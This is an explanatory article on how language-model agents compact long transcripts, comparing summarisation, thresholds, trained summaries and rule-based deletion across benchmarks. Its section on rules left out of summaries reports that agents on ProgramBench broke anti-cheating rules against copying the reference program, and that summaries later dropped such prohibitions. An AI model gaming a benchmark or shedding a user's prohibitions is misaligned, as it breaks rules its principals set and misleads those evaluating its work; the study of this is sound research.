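An agent built on a language model usually keeps its history as text. When a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, the program around the model, known as a scaffold, appends each command and its output to a transcript. The model receives the whole transcript before every new action. When the transcript nearly fills the context window, most scaffolds have the model summarise it and let the agent continue from the summary, a procedure called compaction.

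### How a transcript fills a million tokens

Transcripts grow at very different speeds. In the successful runs collected for *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), short software repairs added about 450 tokens per round, and office work with files and tools added about 2,100. Growth was much faster in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.3-Codex had to reproduce research papers and used 160,000 tokens about every 15 to 25 steps. At that rate a million-token window would last between 95 and 155 steps, but some tasks for terminal agents take more than 300 tool calls.

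*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model. The token total probably counts the transcript again each time the model reads it, which would make the average transcript about 52,000 tokens long.

An agent can also fill its window by working wastefully. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model ran out of its 256,000-token window in 91 of 2,193 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. After extra training on 500 billion tokens, the same kind of model ran out in 13.

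### One compaction, step by step

The version that Salle and colleagues took as their baseline works like this:

1. After every model turn, the scaffold compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most scaffolds set it at 90 to 95% of the window.
2. Once the transcript reaches the threshold, the scaffold adds a request for a summary. The request asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, which of the user's constraints should persist, and which technical decisions it made and why.
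3. The model writes the summary with the whole transcript still in view.
4. The scaffold starts a fresh context that contains the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the summary and an instruction to continue.
5. The agent works on until it reaches the threshold again. The next summary covers the old summary and everything since.

Some scaffolds also keep the user's task and the most recent steps word for word. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the new context for this case as

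$$\tilde h_t=\left(I,\;m_t,\;a_{t-k},o_{t-k},\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1}\right)$$

where $I$ is the system prompt with the task, $m_t$ is the summary, and the rest are the last $k$ actions and their outputs.

An agent that summarises its own transcript uses segment-level recurrence with text as the memory. As with RSM's learned summary tokens, a fact from an early segment survives only if every later summary repeats it. The segments are far longer, though, since RSM rewrote its memory every 32 steps. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the agents of Salle and colleagues averaged between 1 and 28 rewrites per run, depending on the model, and with a threshold of 380,000 they averaged no more than two. A person can read and correct the memory, but ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the model's choice of words, so no gradient from a later error reaches the summary that caused it.

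### Lengthening the window instead

Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that by the end of 2024 many developers expected long windows to make careful selection of context unnecessary. Google's Gemini 1.5 had raised the limit from about 128,000 tokens to a million. Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million but was never widely adopted.

A long window also retains the model's mistakes. Breunig's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. The player has to bribe a guard with a drink, which is lemonade in the original game and tea in a remake. The model was playing the original but spent many hours trying to find tea.

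To isolate the effect of input length, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words. The models became less reliable as the input grew, a decline now called context rot.

Results for newer models point in both directions:

| Test | Model | Effect of a million-token window (points) |
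|---|---|---|
| Software tasks one after another in a single session | GPT-5.4 | −4.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | −7.1 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −15.1 |
| Long tasks, after 2 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.8 |
| Long tasks, after 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.4 |

The first three rows come from *No Reset* (2026) and the last two from *EdgeBench* (2026), where the comparison was a 200,000-token window. Opus 4.8 is a newer model and may use long inputs better. The tasks also differ. In a session with many separate tasks, much of the old transcript concerns finished work, whereas in one long task it may still be useful. In *No Reset*, a very short window of 32,000 tokens also lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points, even on tasks done one at a time, and two models produced more text because they had to regenerate what the summaries had dropped.

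Some failures blamed on context rot may instead come from the number of steps in a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the agent kept its natural transcript, 0.67 when padding lengthened the transcript, and 0.50 when the scaffold compressed it. From 2 to 32 steps, the odds fell to 17% of their starting value with the natural transcript and to 6% with the compressed one. Padding lowered success overall but did not make the decline steeper, while compression did. In this test, the number of steps therefore mattered more than the length of the text.

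A model's advertised context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. *Priming Base Models* reports that a model with a million-token window scored 79.9 on the long-context test RULER. Its score fell to 33.0 after further training on inputs of at most 256,000 tokens, then rose to 81.0 after a short stage of training on long inputs.

### Five ways to shorten a transcript

Salle and colleagues compared five kinds of compaction inside one scaffold, OpenCode, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics card to improve a small language model. To limit cost, they chose three papers, two programs and six combinations of model and target, and ran each setting twice.

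The table gives scores on PaperBench at a threshold of 160,000 tokens, counting only runs with a valid submission. Each variant changes the plain summary in one way.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also clear old tool outputs | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Also save the full transcript to a file | about the same | about the same | 0.24 |
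| Remove the model's reasoning before summarising | no loss | 0.43 | no loss |
| Let the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | about the same | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No variant beat the plain summary on any of the three benchmarks. Saving the transcript to a file makes compaction lossless in principle, but it didn't help, perhaps because an agent searches the file only if it detects a sign that something is missing. Haiku's summaries worked for Opus, also an Anthropic model, but failed for both OpenAI models, so a compaction method that works for one model may not work for another.

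Salle and colleagues also raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 then compacted 0.7 times per run instead of 4.9, and GPT-5.4 compacted 2.0 times instead of 15.1, but their scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window is 400,000 tokens, improved on PaperBench from 0.38 to about 0.60 once the threshold reached 260,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to tell whether the threshold affects its scores. For the million-token models, these thresholds are only 16 to 38% of the window, so the experiment doesn't show how those models perform when the window is nearly full. With six PaperBench runs per setting, it could also miss a moderate effect.

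Salle and colleagues think compaction did so little damage mainly because of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's progress is in files it can reread. They contrast this with an earlier result for a GPT-5-based agent that compacts its context. That agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where it searches for documents that contain the answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

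### Rules that the summaries leave out

An agent cannot recover an instruction from its files if the instruction exists only in the conversation. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the reference program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. This scaffold removes the user's first message, with these rules, at the first compaction. After that, the agent has only the rules that its summary repeats.

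On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary instructions explicitly call for constraints. A language model counted the omissions, and a human check of 110 summaries closely matched its counts. Where the two differed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

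The agents lose rules more slowly than they would if every rewrite dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did. At that rate, about 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth summary. Some models evidently keep repeating a rule once they have written it down. Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The GPT models also summarise more often, so they probably produce most of the late summaries, and part of the rise in omissions from the first summary to the thirtieth may come from the changing mix of models.

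The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the rules to go missing, since a model already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

Researchers extracted 269 instructions that ordinary users had given before a compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because a summary written to help the agent continue tends to keep what the next step requires, which rarely includes prohibitions.

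Keeping the first message word for word is a simple way to preserve rules that the user states at the start, but rules added later need some other protection.

### Cutting a successful run in half

Salle and colleagues let their agents work for hours, so an agent that lost something had time to find it again. CompAct-Bench gives agents no extra steps for this. Chen, Chen and colleagues collected tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They cut one successful run of each task at 25, 50 or 75% of its length, and the model under test compressed the history up to that point to a tenth of its characters. The agent then continued from the same state of the environment, with the original task still in view. It could take no more steps than remained in the successful run.

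Twelve models wrote summaries. After compaction, the agent solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, with 68.5% for summaries by Claude Opus 5 and 46.0% for those by the weakest model. The step limit accounts for some of the loss, since even an agent with its full history could need more steps on a second attempt. But the limit was the same for every summary, so the models can still be compared.

The effect of a late cut depended on the kind of work:

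| Cut after | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only | Coding, starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In the "files only" column, the agent got the half-finished code but no summary. Adding the summary didn't help when the transcript was cut a quarter of the way through. With later cuts it added about 14 points, presumably because it recorded decisions and failed attempts that aren't visible in the code. A search agent has no such files. Its findings exist only in the transcript, so the later the cut, the more the summary must include.

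The software runs averaged only 8,800 tokens. A summary at the 25% mark had to fit into roughly 230 tokens, a limit no real scaffold would use, so the coding scores are weak evidence about compaction at 160,000 tokens.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also compared failed runs with the summaries behind them. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. When a summary presented a guess as settled, the agent tended to stop early with a wrong answer. These are correlations among failures, but they are what one would expect from each kind of error. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) addresses the second kind by checking every entry of the summary after each compaction against the tool outputs and the previous summary, and deleting the entries that neither supports. A user's rule comes from neither source, so this filter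 is safest in a scaffold that stores the user's instructions separately.

### Training the agent to write its summaries

The quality of an agent's summaries affects its final result. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept one agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

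They then trained agents to write better summaries. Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of words, so they used reinforcement learning, which treats each word of the summary as an action. If the agent solves the task, training makes the words it chose more probable, in both its summaries and its commands. A second network, the critic, estimates the chance of success at each point, and each word gets credit for the difference between the result and this estimate. The summaries get no separate score, since nobody knows in advance which details the agent will need.

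Compaction causes two problems for this scheme. It splits a run into segments that the training program handles one by one, and a simple program would place the final reward at the end of every segment. A summary from early in the run would then look as though it had led directly to success. Li, Hou and colleagues shrink the credit according to how much work was still to come:

$$\hat A_{s,i}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

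Here $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the credit of word $i$ computed within segment $s$ alone, $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9999, a segment followed by 10,000 such tokens would keep 37% of its credit.

The other problem is that summaries are much shorter than stretches of ordinary work. Averaging over segments would give each word of a summary far more weight than a word elsewhere, so the training averages over tokens instead.

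| GLM-4.5-Air, compacting at 80,000 tokens | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, summaries excluded from the loss | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL solved 6.6 percentage points more of the 200 sampled repairs (about 13) and 4.9 points more of the 89 terminal tasks (about four) than the same model with untrained compaction. Ordinary training already added 2.7 and 2.3 points, so only part of the gain comes from better summaries. The summaries grew longer during CompactionRL training but shrank when the loss excluded them.

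Li, Hou and colleagues also trained a version with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. It scored 64.0 and 22.1%, less than CompactionRL. But CompactionRL can compact up to three times, so its agent can work through about 320,000 tokens in all. The comparison therefore shows what a fixed window can do with good summaries, not that a summary is better than the full text.

### Rewarding summaries that leave behaviour unchanged

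The final result is a crude signal for one summary among hundreds of actions. Jiang and colleagues add a more direct one in RECAP. A good summary, they argue, should lead the agent to act as it would have acted with the full history. They measure how far it falls short with

$$D_t=\mathbb E\left[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde h_t,s_j)\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,s_j)\Big)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the history before compaction, $\tilde h_t$ is the compacted context, $s_j$ is everything that has happened since the compaction up to token $j$, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

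Suppose the model would open the right file with probability 0.9 given the full history but only 0.5 given the summary, and would otherwise open a wrong one. The divergence is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$, and every word of the summary receives this penalty, scaled by a fixed weight. Training also corrects the action itself. Opening the right file gets a bonus of $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$, and opening a wrong one gets a penalty of $\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx-1.61$. Neither signal requires extra runs.

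Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a 32,000-token window. It scored 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the task reward alone gave 58.2% and 46.8%, and a version with a 128,000-token window and no compaction reached 63.8% and 55.5%. RECAP therefore recovered most of the difference between those two baselines on search and about half of it on coding. The search result is less certain because the four evaluation runs had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

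By itself, the penalty on summaries changed the scores by only −1.5 and +1.1 points. The full gain also required correcting later actions. The comparison of behaviour stops at the next compaction, so this signal gives no credit for keeping a fact that becomes useful only later. For such facts the agent still depends on the final reward, much as Memo learned less from its memory when gradients could reach only two segments back.

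### T1, where 98.3% of the summaries failed

Compaction can also fail without any visible error. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 64.0%. In one training campaign, the requested summary length did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The program then fell back on a short fragment of the history.

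The agents kept working and collecting rewards, but they repeated finished tasks, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. Yang and colleagues point out that longer runs can mean more useful work, repetition that happens to earn reward, or lost memory. A penalty on length would have discouraged the repetition without fixing its cause. They recommend checking what remains in an agent's context after each compaction before changing the reward.

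The data collection method could make such a failure harder to notice. To save time, the program launched more runs than it needed and cancelled the slowest, 48 of 561 in one measured step. Runs still compacting near their deadline were among the slowest, so the cancelled runs would include many of those in which memory mattered most.

### Letting the model choose the moment

Summarising at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent in the middle of an argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues had a small model summarise its work on competition mathematics at regular intervals. Summarising turned a wrong answer into a correct one 1,486 times and a correct answer into a wrong one 1,009 times.

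Their alternative, SelfCompact, asks the model at intervals whether to summarise its transcript now. A short checklist tells the model to summarise when it has resolved a sub-question and to wait when it is stuck or partway through a derivation. The model must quote evidence from the transcript. The question goes at the end of the transcript, so the key-value cache stays valid and asking takes little extra computation. The table gives average accuracy on three search benchmarks, with the cost per benchmark question in brackets.

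| Model | No compaction | At 30% of the window | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

SelfCompact was the most accurate method for all three models. It cost much less than no compaction, but slightly more than a fixed threshold for two of the models. When GLM-4.7-Flash had to decide when to compact without the checklist, its accuracy fell to 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed threshold. All three models were open-weight, and stronger models may be able to decide when to compact without the checklist.

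### Deleting by rule instead of summarising

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, delete parts of the transcript instead of summarising the whole of it. As their agent works, it labels each stretch as exploration or action and records which explorations each action relied on. When the transcript exceeds a budget, which they set at 80,000 tokens, a fixed rule deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already in the files. The rule deletes an exploration only after every action that relied on it is gone. It never deletes the user's messages, so instructions cannot disappear, but it depends on the agent labelling its work correctly.

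One agent ran all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session, which processed 80 million tokens and cost about $55. It solved 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own fresh session, so the old history did not noticeably lower its score. The result doesn't show that the agent remembered anything, because the tasks are independent and it did about as well without the history.

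A smaller trial used tasks that build on each other. In the Linux kernel, the agent first added a system call and then had to expose its output elsewhere. With deletion by rule, the details of the first task were still in the context. With ordinary compaction, the summary described what the call did but not how it fitted into the kernel, so the agent had to explore the code again. Across three such projects, deletion cost 23% less than compaction. But each project was run only once, and in the last kernel task the agent with deletion got stuck in a loop until a person stepped in.

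With a tighter budget of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-reading code that the rule had deleted from its context.
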